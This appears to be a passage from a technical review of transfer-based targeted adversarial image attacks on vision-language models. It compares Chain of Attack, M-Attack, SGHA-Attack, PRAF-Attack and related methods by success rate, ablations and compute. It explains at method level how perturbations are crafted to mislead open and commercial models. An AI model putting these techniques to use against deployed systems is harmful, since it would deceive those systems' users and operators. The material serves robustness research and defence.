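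In the rerun, Chain of Attack hit the target on 42.4% of images with a 13-billion-parameter LLaVA, compared with 0.3% calculated from the original figures. The choice of surrogate may explain the difference. Wang, Luo and colleagues list separate layer choices in their own attack for ViT-B, ViT-L and ViT-G encoders, the three types that the victims contain, which suggests they matched the surrogate to the victim. If they did so for every attack, the high success on LLaVA would be largely due to using a surrogate very similar to LLaVA's own encoder.

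Wang, Luo and colleagues also passed the images through four defences before showing them to the victims, and this changed the ranking. Chain of Attack then had more hits than MF-ii in 18 of 24 combinations of victim and defence, and all six exceptions involve LLaVA or LLaVA-NeXT. One defence, which stores each colour value with 4 bits instead of 8, cut MF-ii's hits on BLIP-2 from 82.8% to 42.6% and Chain of Attack's from 80.2% to 56.4%.

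They attribute Chain of Attack's losses under defence to fine-grained noise from its auxiliary network. This is hard to reconcile with the pseudocode, in which the captioning model passes no gradient to the image, or with the results for MF-ii, which has no captioning model but usually lost more. The captions may even have helped the images withstand the defences, but so may the blended embeddings or the contrastive objective.

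In another rerun, reported in *Enhancing Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models via Intermediate Projector* (2025), Chain of Attack succeeded more often than MF-ii on four of five victim models, including MiniGPT-4 (74.8% against 72.6%) and LLaVA (49.5% against 47.3%), but less often on LLaVA-NeXT (28.9% against 34.2%). The two reruns therefore rank the attacks the same way on LLaVA-NeXT but differently on MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA. If the success rate here gives half credit for wrong answers, as the original one did, Chain of Attack's leads of about two points could come from causing more wrong answers.

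*Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* reports the worst results for Chain of Attack. With a budget of 16/255 and 300 steps, the attack succeeded on 0.1% to 0.3% of 1,000 image pairs against six open models, including a 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.6, and on none against six commercial models. As in the tests of IAU-FOA, an attack succeeded if a language model rated two descriptions as similar, with a threshold of 0.5. Several other attacks passed this test more than half the time, so it wasn't unreasonably strict.

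This comparison was uneven because Chain of Attack used one surrogate model and most of its rivals used several. The reruns aren't neutral either, because each of these papers proposes a competing attack, and Haobo Wang, Weiqi Luo and Xiaojun Jia co-wrote both *SGHA-Attack* and the PRAF-Attack paper.

The captions probably don't cause the failures on commercial models, since MF-ii, which doesn't use captions, also fails on them. Wang, Luo and colleagues ran MF-ii with three CLIP surrogates, a budget of 16/255 and 300 steps, and it never hit the target in 100 tries on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 or Claude 3.5. Under the same conditions, M-Attack, which compares randomly cropped parts of the image with the target, hit it 47 times on GPT-4o. Neither MF-ii nor Chain of Attack uses random crops, and this may have lowered their success rates more than captions could have raised them.

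## Does it help to change the target during the attack?

PRAF-Attack aims at a coarse version of its target picture first and a sharp version last. In a test on five victim models, this raised its success rate by about 4 percentage points compared with aiming at the sharp version throughout. Several other attacks also seem to change their goal partway, but their gains probably come mostly from something else, such as working on a hidden layer of the surrogate or averaging over many versions of the target. Chain of Attack changes its captions during the attack but keeps its target fixed.

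### Two objectives and a hidden layer

The "intermediate" in intermediate-level attacks refers to a hidden layer of the surrogate model, not to a point partway through the attack. But the early ones do change their objective once, because they run in two stages.

In the Intermediate Level Attack (ILA), by Huang and colleagues, the first stage is an ordinary attack that turns the image x into x′. If F(x) is the list of values that x produces in the chosen layer, the difference F(x′) − F(x) is the guide for the second stage, which looks for a new image x″ that maximises

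( F(x″) − F(x) ) · ( F(x′) − F(x) )

This dot product grows if the new image moves the layer's values further, or in a direction closer to the guide. Huang and colleagues expected larger perturbations to transfer better, but the budget limits how much the pixels can change. The values in a hidden layer can move much further while the picture still looks the same.

The second stage starts again from the original image, so all the changes in the final image serve a single goal, which the first attack helped to define.

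The table gives each model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 images that Huang and colleagues altered using ResNet18 as the surrogate. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

| Model | Momentum, 20 steps | Momentum, 10 steps, then ILA, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 (surrogate) | 5.7% | 11.3% |
| SENet18 | 33.8% | 30.6% |
| DenseNet121 | 35.1% | 30.4% |
| GoogLeNet | 45.1% | 37.7% |

ILA made the attack weaker on the surrogate and stronger on every victim, as one would expect if it reduced overfitting. It gave a much larger boost to the Carlini-Wagner attack, which barely transferred on its own. After 1,000 iterations of that attack, GoogLeNet still classified 90.6% of the images correctly. After 500 iterations followed by ILA, it classified 57.3% correctly.

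ILA keeps only the final image of the first stage. Li, Guo and Chen (2020), in *Yet Another Intermediate-Level Attack*, use all the temporary images along the way as well. For the temporary image at step t, let dₜ be its change to the hidden layer and lₜ its loss. They fit a linear model that predicts the loss from the change, and the model's weights w become the guide. When they penalise large weights very heavily, the guide simplifies to a multiple of

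Σₜ lₜ dₜ

The simple sum combines all the temporary changes, with more weight on those with a higher loss. On CIFAR-100 it gave an average success rate of 79.38%, and the best version of the fitted model gave 79.55%, so the fitting added almost nothing. Neither guide depends on the order in which the temporary images appeared.

Li, Guo and Chen also varied the number of steps in the first stage. Plain iteration transferred better on its own with more steps, but the second stage transferred best when its guide came from about ten steps, and worse when it came from 100. They suggest that the later images overfit the surrogate more. If so, an attack can overfit more even while its own transfer improves, and the overfitting shows only when something else depends on the attack's direction.

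### One objective instead of two

*Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) identified a weakness in both of these two-stage methods. The dot product increases with length as well as with alignment in direction, so the second stage can gain length by losing some alignment, or the reverse.

Suppose the hidden layer has two values and the guide is (2, 1). A change of (4, 2) points in the same direction as the guide and has a dot product of 10 with it. A change of (5, 0) also has a dot product of 10, although it leaves the second value unchanged. Its cosine similarity with the guide is 0.89, compared with 1 for (4, 2).

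In a simplified test with two VGG-19 networks that shared their early layers, Li and colleagues found that ILA's changes had a cosine similarity of roughly 0.90 with the guide. Changes exactly along the guide fooled the victim more thoroughly, even when somewhat shorter.

Their remedy needs only one stage. Split the surrogate into the layers up to the chosen one, h, and the remaining layers, g. *Perturbation decay* then looks for the altered image x′ that maximises

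J( g( h(x) + ( h(x′) − h(x) ) / γ ), y )

where J is the usual loss and γ is a number greater than 1. If γ is 10, the later layers receive only a tenth of the change that the altered image causes in the hidden layer, and the attack has to raise the loss with that tenth. When the victim processes the finished image, it responds to the whole change. In the surrogate's hidden layer, the whole change points in exactly the same direction as the tenth and is ten times as long. The loss won't be ten times as high, because the later layers aren't linear.

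Li and colleagues tested this on ImageNet with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, 13 victim models, a perturbation budget of 8/255 and 100 steps for every attack.

| Attack | Average success on 13 victims |
|---|---|
| Plain iteration | 22.4% |
| Momentum | 28.6% |
| Diverse inputs (DIM) | 46.9% |
| Later version of the method by Li, Guo and Chen | 47.0% |
| Perturbation decay | 57.1% |

Setting γ to 1 switches the decay off and leaves an ordinary iterative attack. Every larger value that Li and colleagues tried gave better transfer on both ImageNet and CIFAR-10, so the decay helps. They also added random noise to the image at each step, because the strongest competing attacks use random changes, and this noise may account for some of the improvement over the ordinary attack. The choice of layer mattered less than one might expect, since average success on ImageNet stayed above 53% for any of the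 first eleven positions in the network.

They explain the improvement by the similarity between the surrogate's gradient and the victim's. The two become less alike as plain iteration proceeds, partly because the surrogate is soon thoroughly fooled and the victim isn't, so their predictions differ. An attack with decay computes its gradient as if the image were less adversarial than it is, which keeps the surrogate's predictions closer to the victim's. In ten pairs of VGG-19 networks, the gradients stayed more alike with decay than without it, especially after the first 20 steps.

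Perturbation decay keeps the same objective throughout the attack. It outperforms the two-stage methods, which suggests that they succeeded because they used a hidden layer, not because they switched objectives. The evidence is indirect, because the methods also differ in other ways.

### From a coarse target to a sharp one

PRAF-Attack, described in *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment*, changes its target during a single run. It divides its 300 steps into three equal stages and prepares a separate target for each.

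The first stage uses a version of the target picture that has been shrunk from 224 by 224 pixels to 56 by 56, which keeps one pixel in sixteen, and then enlarged to its original size by turning each remaining pixel into a 4 by 4 block. The second stage uses a version shrunk to 112 by 112 and enlarged with 2 by 2 blocks. The third stage uses the original picture.

The idea is to settle the overall layout before adding detail. According to the PRAF-Attack paper, an attack that aims at the sharp image from the start tends to fit fine details that affect only the surrogate model.

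Two other components run alongside the stages. *Layer selection* picks hidden layers in the surrogates to match in addition to the final embedding. It favors layers whose gradients point in a similar direction to the final embedding's gradient. *Patch filtering* then compares small patches of the altered image with the corresponding patches of the target and ignores those that match worst. Without it, the attack would push a patch of empty sky to resemble a face because the two are in the same place.

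The algorithm selects layers again at the start of each stage, but always using the unaltered image and the sharp target. Unless random cropping affects the calculation, it should pick the same layers every time, so only the target's resolution should differ between stages.

The paper measures each component's effect by removing one at a time and testing the rest on 100 image pairs. The five victim models are Qwen2.5-VL-7B, LLaVA-1.6-13B, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 and Claude 4.6.

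| Version | Average success | Loss from removing the component |
|---|---|---|
| Complete attack | 81.4% | |
| Without stages | 77.6% | 3.8 points |
| Without patch filtering | 76.2% | 5.2 points |
| Without layer selection | 62.8% | 18.6 points |

Staging contributes the least of the three. The 3.8-point gain is 19 more successes out of 500, and if all 500 outcomes were independent, chance would produce a difference at least this large, in either direction, about one time in seven. Success was higher with staging on all five victim models, by 1 to 7 points, but they were presumably tested on the same altered images, so their agreement is weaker evidence than five independent results would be.

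The 3.8 points may also be slightly too high. The researchers tried between one and five stages, also on 100 pairs, and kept three because it did best. Their 100 pairs also seem to have been easy, since the complete attack averaged only 75.0% on the same five victims in the main test of 1,000 pairs.

One result doesn't fit the paper's explanation very well. The researchers compared nine ways of shrinking and enlarging the target, and the blocky method worked best, ahead of smoother methods that blend neighbouring pixels. If coarse targets help because they remove fine detail, the smoother methods should work at least as well, since blocks add sharp edges that the original picture didn't have. The researchers argue that blending blurs the outlines that the early stages rely on.

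### How well PRAF-Attack transfers

The main test used a budget of 16/255 and 300 steps. The averages below come from the published results for each victim.

| Attack | Target picture | Six open models | Six commercial models |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | Changing crops | 56.3% | 43.4% |
| M-Attack-V2 | Several target images | 74.4% | 60.4% |
| MPCAttack | Original picture throughout | 79.9% | 66.9% |
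| PRAF-Attack | Coarse, then sharp | 87.7% | 75.1% |

PRAF-Attack had the highest success rate on all twelve models. Among the commercial ones, it ranged from 60.8% on GPT-5.4 to 92.5% on GPT-4o.

MPCAttack is the most informative comparison because it uses the same five surrogates, which include models trained in very different ways, and combines their features. It keeps one target image throughout, yet it beat both versions of M-Attack on average. PRAF-Attack scores about 8 points higher than MPCAttack in each column. If staging adds 3.8 points here too, it accounts for roughly half of that lead, and the other components account for the rest.

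### Crops that change at random

*A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025) introduces M-Attack. At each step, the attack takes a random crop of the altered image, resizes it, and makes the crop's embedding more similar to that of a crop of the target image. The target therefore changes from step to step, in no particular order.

That paper's full title claims a success rate of over 90% on GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. Other groups have reported far lower rates, including Wang, Luo and colleagues, who introduced SGHA-Attack, and Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*.

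| Rerun | Budget and steps | Victims | M-Attack's success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Luo and colleagues | 8/255, 100 | Six open models | 4.4% to 23.1% |
| Wang, Luo and colleagues | 8/255, 100 | GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0, Claude 3.5 | 4%, 3%, 1% |
| Wang, Luo and colleagues | 16/255, 300 | GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0, Claude 3.5 | 47%, 45%, 7% |
| PRAF-Attack paper | 16/255, 300 | GPT-4o | 68.1% |
| PRAF-Attack paper | 16/255, 300 | GPT-5.4 | 23.0% |
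| Nie and colleagues | 16/255, 300 | GPT-5.4 | 29.1% |

The budget explains much of this. Nie and colleagues ran M-Attack for 300 steps on six commercial models, and its average success rose from 12.2% with a budget of 8/255 to 29.7% with 12/255 and 39.7% with 16/255. The first two averages seem to come from 100 image pairs and the last from 1,000, but the gap between 12% and 40% is too large for the difference in sample size to matter much. On GPT-4o, Wang, Luo and colleagues raised both the budget and the number of steps, and M-Attack's successes rose from 4 in 100 to 47 in 100.

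The choice of victim model matters about as much. In the PRAF-Attack tests, M-Attack succeeded nearly three times as often on GPT-4o as on GPT-5.4 with the same settings, so we can't assume that a result on one model holds for others in its family.

However, the budget and the choice of victim model don't explain M-Attack's low success on open models. With the same budget and number of steps, MF-ii, which aims at one fixed picture, hit the target three to ten times as often as M-Attack on these models. On the commercial models, M-Attack hit the target more often than MF-ii.

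The surrogates may be the reason. For each open model, Wang, Luo and colleagues appear to have used a single surrogate that closely resembled the victim's encoder, whereas they used three CLIP encoders for the commercial models. Overfitting the surrogate does little harm when the victim is nearly the same. Random crops then mostly make the task harder, because the perturbation has to work on many different pieces of the image after only 100 small steps. When the victim differs more from the surrogates, a perturbation that works on many pieces is more likely to transfer.

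The studies also measure success differently. In the SGHA-Attack study, GPT-4 compared the victim model's answer with the target text. The PRAF-Attack paper and Nie and colleagues instead compared the victim's descriptions of the altered image and the target image, with a similarity cut-off of 0.5. On GPT-4o, M-Attack's success rate falls from 68.1% to 38.3% if the cut-off is raised to 0.7, and to 6.4% at 0.9. PRAF-Attack's falls from 92.5% to 73.7% and 20.6%. A cut-off below 0.5 would raise M-Attack's rate, so two studies could report success rates above 90% and below 50% for much the same images.

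### Reducing the noise

Changing the crop between steps makes the gradient noisy. Two crops of the same picture can push a pixel value in opposite directions, so some steps undo earlier ones. M-Attack-V2 reduces this noise by using several crops at every step, and it also adds auxiliary target images. If the crops' errors were independent, averaging the gradients from four crops would halve the random part of the gradient and leave the part they share unchanged.

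In tests by Nie and colleagues, M-Attack-V2 had a higher average success rate than M-Attack, at 65.5% versus 36.2% on ten commercial models and 69.6% versus 49.1% on 14 other models. The proportional gap was largest with the smallest budget, where M-Attack-V2 reached 33.2% and M-Attack 12.2% on six commercial models. But M-Attack-V2 also used a fourth surrogate, so the improvement can't all be due to reduced noise.

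M-Attack-V2 follows the average of its crops more closely than M-Attack does, and it transfers better. This suggests that the benefit of random crops doesn't come from constantly changing the target, because a steadier target should then have made the attack worse.

### Several references at once

SGHA-Attack uses several target pictures but never switches between them. Wang, Luo and colleagues use an image generator to produce a pool of pictures from the target text, then keep the five closest to the text according to the surrogate model. They alter the attacked image to increase a weighted average of its similarities to those five.

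Let u be the altered image's embedding, eₖ the embedding of picture k and wₖ that picture's weight. With all embeddings scaled to length 1, each similarity is a dot product, so

Σₖ wₖ (u · eₖ) = u · ( Σₖ wₖ eₖ )

The bracket on the right is a single vector that stays the same throughout the attack. In the final embedding, aiming at five pictures is therefore the same as aiming at one point between them, which need not be the embedding of any actual picture. SGHA-Attack also matches averages of the five pictures' features in several hidden layers, and pulls the image towards the target text both in those layers and in the final embedding.

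The published formula computes nearly a plain average, because its weights come from a softmax that first divides each similarity by 5. If one picture's similarity to the text is 0.1 higher than another's, its weight is only 2% larger. The weights would differ more if the code scaled the similarities up before this step.

Wang, Luo and colleagues measured the effects of the attack's parts by adding them to MF-it. The table shows how often each version hit the target. The MF-ii row comes from their main comparison.

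| Version | UniDiffuser | BLIP-2 | LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only (MF-it) | 48.2% | 70.6% | 27.6% |
| One picture only (MF-ii) | 72.1% | 82.8% | 61.0% |
| Text and five pictures | 83.2% | 83.3% | 66.1% |
| Text and hidden layers | 84.9% | 92.3% | 92.9% |
| Complete attack | 89.4% | 94.7% | 96.4% |

Adding five pictures to the text helps a great deal, but most of that improvement may come from having any picture at all. MF-ii, which uses one picture and no text, scores lower than the third row by 11 points on UniDiffuser, 5 on LLaVA and less than 1 on BLIP-2. Some of that gap may come from the lack of text.

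A test on UniDiffuser that varied the number of pictures suggests the same. The average CLIP score was 69.7 for the baseline and 74.2 with one picture. Five pictures scored highest. The published scores with five are 75.5 without the hidden layers and 77.1 for the complete attack, so going from one picture to five added between 1 and 3 points, depending on which version the test used. Using more than five lowered the score slightly.

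The hidden layers made the bigger difference on BLIP-2 and LLaVA. The hidden-layer row still depends on the five pictures, because its targets are averages over them. But the result agrees with the PRAF-Attack ablation, where choosing hidden layers also helped much more than varying the target.

Averaged references also help when combined with random crops. When Wang, Luo and colleagues added their method to M-Attack and attacked commercial models with a budget of 16/255, the success rate rose from 47% to 79% on GPT-4o, from 45% to 67% on Gemini 2.0 and from 7% to 26% on Claude 3.5.

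### Order or variety?

PRAF-Attack's stages use three versions of the picture in a particular order, instead of a single target. Removing the stages removes both the extra versions and the order, so the 3.8 points could come from either.

Most of the other evidence favours variety. Li, Guo and Chen get a better guide from a sum that ignores order. M-Attack's crops come in random order, and SGHA-Attack uses all its references at once. None of these results rules out an added benefit from choosing the order well.

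An example with a single pixel value shows how the order of the targets could affect an attack. Suppose there are two targets, and raising the value by one level improves the match with the first by 3 units and worsens the match with the second by 1 unit. At each step, the attack changes the value by one level in the direction of the gradient's sign.

- If the attack averages the two targets, the slope is (3 − 1)/2 = 1. The value rises at every step until it reaches the upper limit.
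- If the attack alternates between the targets, the value goes up one level and down one level, and ends up where it started.
- If the attack pursues the first target for many steps and then the second, the value rises to the upper limit and then falls to the lower one.

When both targets push a pixel in the same direction, averaging, alternating and staging all change it in the same way. When the targets push it in opposite directions, averaging follows the stronger push, alternating leaves the pixel almost unchanged, and staging follows whichever target comes last. Random crops resemble alternating because they preserve the changes that many views of the target have in common and cancel many of the others, which may partly explain why they transfer.

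In PRAF-Attack, the last stage has more than enough steps to undo the changes made in earlier stages. Each pixel value can move up to 16 levels in either direction from its original value, in steps of one level, so it can cross its whole permitted range in 32 steps, and each stage has 100. The coarse targets can therefore affect the result only by changing the image the last stage starts from. That can still matter, because a real model's gradient depends on the current image, but it is unsurprising if the gain is modest.

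Running the stages backwards would be a misleading test because the attack would finish on the coarsest picture, while the judge compares the victim's answer with its description of the sharp one. The reversed attack could lose for that reason alone. A fairer test would keep the last 100 steps the same and vary only the first 200.

| First 200 steps | Last 100 steps | What it would test |
|---|---|---|
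| 56 pixels, then 112 | 224 pixels | The published order |
| 112 pixels, then 56 | 224 pixels | The opposite order |
| 56 or 112 pixels, at random | 224 pixels | Variety without order |
| Average of the 56- and 112-pixel embeddings | 224 pixels | A fixed mixture |
| 224 pixels | 224 pixels | No coarse targets |

If the published order beat the next three versions, the order of the targets would matter. If those four versions did equally well and all beat the last, any exposure to coarse targets would be enough. Testing the fixed mixture would also show whether the early target has to change.

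PRAF-Attack builds on M-Attack's random crops, so its target varies a good deal even without stages. The crops may already supply most of the variety that stages could add, so the experiment would need a second run without crops. It would also need far more than 100 image pairs. With 1,000 pairs, a true difference of 3.8 points would be about twice the typical chance variation, even if every image gave the same result on all the victim models.

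## What does each kind of attack cost?

The amount of compute an attack needs depends mostly on how many gradients it calculates. Each gradient takes a forward pass through the surrogate to calculate the loss and a backward pass to calculate how the loss changes with each pixel value. FGSM needs one gradient per image, and PGD with T steps needs T. Using an ensemble of M surrogates multiplies the number of gradients by M, and averaging gradients over several altered copies of the image multiplies it again by the number of copies.

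A backward pass takes about as much compute as a forward pass when the surrogate's weights stay fixed. Hou and colleagues estimate that 20 to 100 steps of PGD take roughly 40 to 200 times as much compute as classifying the image.

### What the captions add

Chain of Attack also generates and encodes a caption at every step. The table counts the work for 1,000 images, leaving out preparation.

| Attack | Gradients | Captions | Text encodings |
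|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| PGD, 100 steps | 100,000 | 0 | 0 |
| PGD, 100 steps, five surrogates | 500,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Chain of Attack, 100 steps | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |

Each caption takes several passes because GPT-2, which generates the captions for ClipCap, runs once for each word or word fragment. At about ten of these per caption, 100,000 captions need about a million runs. A program can caption many images at once, but the attack can't compute the gradient for an image until its caption is finished. Xie and colleagues' pseudocode also calls the image encoder twice per step, once for the caption and once for the comparison, although one pass could serve both.

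Before the first step, the attack needs 1,000 generated target pictures, 1,000 descriptions of the original images and 1,000 shortened target texts. MF-ii needs the target pictures too. SGHA-Attack generates a pool of pictures for each target but computes the features of the chosen ones only once, so aiming at five pictures instead of one adds very little computation to each step.

Writing a new caption only every tenth step would cut the number of captions from 100,000 to 10,000. Small changes to the image often don't change the wording, so this might reduce the success rate only slightly, but Xie and colleagues don't report trying it.

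### Chain of Attack's efficiency claim

Xie and colleagues say that their attack, Chain of Attack, is efficient as well as successful. They support this with a chart of CLIP score on UniDiffuser against time per step. In the chart, MF-ii-tt is slow at each step because it repeatedly queries the victim model. Chain of Attack takes much less time per step and, they say, matches or beats query-based attacks in some cases.

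The time needed to attack an image is the time per step multiplied by the number of steps. An attack that takes 1 second per step needs 100 seconds for 100 steps, while one that takes 5 seconds per step needs 50 seconds for 10 steps. The chart's time axis shows time per step, so Chain of Attack would appear in the same place whether it ran for 10 steps or 100, although the longer run would take about ten times as long.

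MF-ii and Chain of Attack both take 100 steps, so the time per step is a fair guide to how their total times compare. Chain of Attack does everything MF-ii does at each step and adds a caption and a text encoding, so it should be slower on the same hardware. If these additions took as long as the gradient, MF-ii could run 200 steps in the same time. Xie and colleagues don't test whether captions are a better use of that time than 100 extra steps.

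The claim also doesn't cover single-step attacks, because the comparison doesn't include FGSM. One step of FGSM on the same surrogate would take less time than one step of Chain of Attack, and FGSM takes only one step. The chart supports only the conclusion that captioning the altered image is faster per step than repeatedly querying the victim model.

### Steps with very different costs

Shahgir, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Random Starts*, counted the arithmetic operations in three attacks that each ran for 300 steps on the same three surrogates. PRAF-Attack needed 57.0 trillion operations per image, MPCAttack 56.1 trillion and M-Attack-V2 1,366 trillion. M-Attack-V2 used 24 times as many operations as PRAF-Attack but succeeded less often on six open models (50.5% against 61.6%).

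Nearly all of PRAF-Attack's operations go into computing its 300 gradients. Each gradient requires a forward and a backward pass through all three surrogates, and each pass takes about 0.09 trillion operations. The 300 gradients therefore take about 300 × 0.18 = 54 trillion operations.

M-Attack-V2 computes gradients for ten crops at every step and also works with altered versions of three target pictures. If it encodes each target once per crop, a step takes

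10 × 0.18 + 30 × 0.09 = 4.5 trillion operations

and 300 steps take 1,350 trillion, close to the published figure. On this reading, 60% of the cost comes from encoding target pictures, which an attack with fixed targets does only once.

The computation an attack needs depends on the size of its surrogates as well as their number. PRAF-Attack with five surrogates needs 893 trillion operations, nearly 16 times as many as with three. One of the five, the CLIP model ViT-g/14, is much larger than any of the original three, which probably explains most of the increase.

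### Reusing computations that barely change

Successive images in an iterative attack are nearly identical, so the surrogate repeats much of its computation. Hou and colleagues measured the values inside a ResNet-18 classifier during an attack on CIFAR-10 images. After a few steps, these values hardly changed from one step to the next, especially in a model trained to resist attacks.

Spiking-PGD recomputes a layer only if its input has changed by more than a set percentage, and otherwise reuses the layer's previous output. Suppose the threshold is 1% and a layer doubles its input. If the input rises from 5.00 to 5.02, the exact output is 10.04, but the method keeps the old output of 10 because the input changed by only 0.4%.

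A reused output doesn't depend on the current image, so an ordinary backward pass would give a gradient of zero through the skipped layers. Hou and colleagues substitute an artificial gradient for those layers. They say this keeps most of the computational savings from the forward pass.

They also prove that the best possible schedule of skipped layers is at least as good as stopping the attack early, because stopping early is one such schedule. The proof doesn't cover their threshold rule, which they use because there are too many schedules to search. With 20 steps and 18 layers, there are 2³⁶⁰.

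In experiments, Spiking-PGD was stronger than existing attacks with the same amount of computation. Using it to train robust models gave comparable results with 30% of the original computation. Strength here is measured by the loss on the model that supplies the gradients, so a stronger attack may not transfer better to other models.

### Learning where to start

A random starting perturbation contains no information about the image or the target. Shahgir and colleagues trained a small network, SPARK, to supply a better one. SPARK receives the original image, the target picture's embeddings and a random perturbation, which it then revises four times. If G is the network's output, each revision computes

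h ← h + G

δ = ε · tanh(h)

where δ is the new perturbation. The function tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so every pixel value stays within the budget ε without clipping. Once trained, SPARK needs no gradients, and the four revisions take only 0.37 trillion operations per image.

The table shows average success on the six open models after 300 steps, first from a random start and then from SPARK's start. The perturbation budget was 16/255, and each test set had 1,000 image pairs.

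| Attack | Classes used in training | New ImageNet classes | ObjectNet, another photo collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack-V2 | 50.5% → 65.8% | 49.7% → 64.5% | 30.7% → 45.4% |
| MPCAttack | 48.5% → 59.9% | 44.7% → 57.8% | 31.6% → 40.9% |
| PRAF-Attack | 61.6% → 69.0% | 58.8% → 66.6% | 43.0% → 52.0% |

When gradient steps follow it, the learned start helps about as much on unfamiliar images as on familiar ones. Without those steps, SPARK's success falls as the images become less familiar, from 53.4% on the first test set to 40.8% on the second and 19.9% on the third.

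Some of the improvement may come from PRAF-Attack's objective rather than from a better starting point. SPARK was trained with that objective, which matches hidden layers, so it may give M-Attack-V2 some of the same benefits. This would help explain why M-Attack-V2 gained twice as many points as PRAF-Attack on the first test set. Starting M-Attack-V2 from a finished PRAF-Attack image would test this and add only 4% to M-Attack-V2's computation.

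SPARK also reduces the number of steps needed. On the first test set, PRAF-Attack reached 63.4% after 50 steps from SPARK's start, slightly more than it reached after 300 steps from a random one. Longer runs narrowed SPARK's lead from 7.4 points to 3.4 after 600 steps, when the attack reached 70.2% from SPARK's start and 66.8% from a random one.

The gains are smaller when the perturbation limit is lower. Shrinking SPARK's perturbations from 16/255 to 8/255 cut their success rate to at most 5.3%. A new generator trained for 8/255 raised PRAF-Attack's success rate after 300 steps from 22.5% to 25.4%, but running PRAF-Attack for 600 steps from a random start gave almost the same result, 25.0%.

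### The cost of training the generator

Shahgir and colleagues trained SPARK for 256,000 rounds on batches of 32 image pairs, or about 8.2 million training examples. At 1.57 trillion operations per example, that comes to 12.9 million trillion operations. They measured 13.1 million trillion, as many as 230,000 three-surrogate runs of PRAF-Attack would take. For a study of 1,000 images, training SPARK would take 230 times as much computation as running PRAF-Attack on every image.

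Training the generator saves more computation than it uses after an estimated 22,000 images. This assumes PRAF-Attack with five surrogates, where 100 steps from SPARK's starting point do about as well as 300 from a random one. With three surrogates, replacing 300 steps with 50 saves only about 47 trillion operations per image, and the break-even point rises to about 278,000 images. Reusing an already trained generator avoids the training computation, if that generator suits the attack's budget.

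### Comparing attacks at equal computation

A researcher can compare attacks fairly by fixing the amount of computation per image and choosing the number of steps, crops and surrogates that fit within it. The table below arranges Shahgir and colleagues' results on the first test set by computation. The figures leave out SPARK's training and are based on the assumption that computation rises in proportion to the number of steps.

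| Attack | Start | Steps | Trillion operations per image | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPARK alone | Random | 0 | 0.4 | 53.4% |
| PRAF-Attack | SPARK | 50 | 10 | 63.4% |
| MPCAttack | Random | 300 | 56 | 48.5% |
| PRAF-Attack | Random | 300 | 57 | 61.6% |
| PRAF-Attack | SPARK | 300 | 57 | 69.0% |
| PRAF-Attack | Random | 600 | 114 | 66.8% |
| PRAF-Attack, five surrogates | Random | 300 | 893 | 72.6% |
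| M-Attack-V2 | Random | 300 | 1,366 | 50.5% |

The three attacks that use 56 to 57 trillion operations are directly comparable, and PRAF-Attack with SPARK's start does best. M-Attack-V2 could take only 12 steps with the same computation. Doubling the number of steps for PRAF-Attack from a random start adds about 5 points, while moving to five surrogates adds 11 points but takes nearly 16 times the computation.

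FGSM takes only one step, but it can use more gradients to choose that step. In experiments by Dong and colleagues with small numbers of gradients, how an attack used its gradients mattered more than how many it used. FGSM with three surrogates transferred better than ten steps of plain iteration on one surrogate, using three gradients instead of ten. Adding momentum to those ten steps made the iterative attack transfer better than the three-surrogate FGSM, with no extra gradients.

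Running time depends on more than the number of operations. Writing a caption word by word, for example, can leave much of a graphics card idle. Measured times include such delays but also depend on the card and the code.

### Do simpler pipelines do as well?

Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured both the time and the success of untargeted attacks on models that match images with captions. Their paper shares its main title, *On Success and Simplicity*, with the 2020 study of targeted attacks. Three earlier attacks, SGA, DRA and SA-AET, replace a word in the caption, alter the image, and then redo the change to the caption.

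The paper's own attack, SimVLA, drops the final stage. It also uses the image to choose which word to replace, and ignores the word least related to the image when altering the pixels. The times below come from 1,000 images with five captions each, using a perturbation limit of 2/255 and ten image steps. Success is the share of correct matches that the attacked CLIP model no longer ranked first when searching for captions.

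| Attack | Seconds per image | Peak memory | Graphics card | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGA | 3.2 | 7.0 GB | RTX 3090 | 32.4% |
| DRA | 6.2 | 7.1 GB | RTX 3090 | 36.7% |
| SA-AET | 8.0 | 9.5 GB | L40S | 37.8% |
| SimVLA | 2.9 | 4.4 GB | RTX 3090 | 52.5% |

SimVLA was faster and more successful than SGA and DRA on the same card, so adjusting for computation could not reverse that ranking. However, it took only 11% less time than SGA. Ren, Zhao and colleagues also say that SimVLA takes only 36% as long as SA-AET, but they ran SA-AET on a different card, the L40S. That card is generally faster, so the real time saving is probably larger.

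Deleting the final stage explains little of this, since it shortened the three earlier attacks by only 4% to 6%. It raised SGA's average success across the twelve published measures of transfer by 2.9 points and DRA's by 0.9, but lowered SA-AET's by 0.3. The SA-AET result contradicts the paper's statement that all three improve on average.

The stage did seem to cause overfitting in SGA. It pushed images and captions further apart on the surrogate but made the attack less successful on the victim. Putting it back into SimVLA lowered success from 52.5% to 45.8%. Choosing the word from the text alone, as the earlier attacks do, lowered it further, to 41.6%. Much of SimVLA's advantage therefore comes from choosing a better word rather than from having fewer stages.

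The advantage also shrinks when the attack is allowed to change the image more. With a budget of 16/255, SimVLA succeeded on 72.2% of matches and SA-AET on 71.3%.

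## What does the choice of attack mean for testing and defending models?

When an attack fails, either the model is robust or the attack was too weak to show that it isn't. Weak attacks are common. Some follow a misleading gradient, some use an unsuitable surrogate model, and some don't account for a processing step that cleans the image.

### Surviving a single step

The usual way to make a model robust is *adversarial training*, in which the model is trained to correctly label adversarial examples generated during training. FGSM keeps the added computation low because it needs only one gradient per example.

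Training on FGSM images can reach a low loss in two ways. The model may become robust, so that no permitted change to an image raises the loss much. Alternatively, the loss surface may bend sharply around each image, so that the gradient is a poor guide to which changes raise the loss, and FGSM produces images that rarely fool the model. Researchers call the second outcome *gradient masking*.

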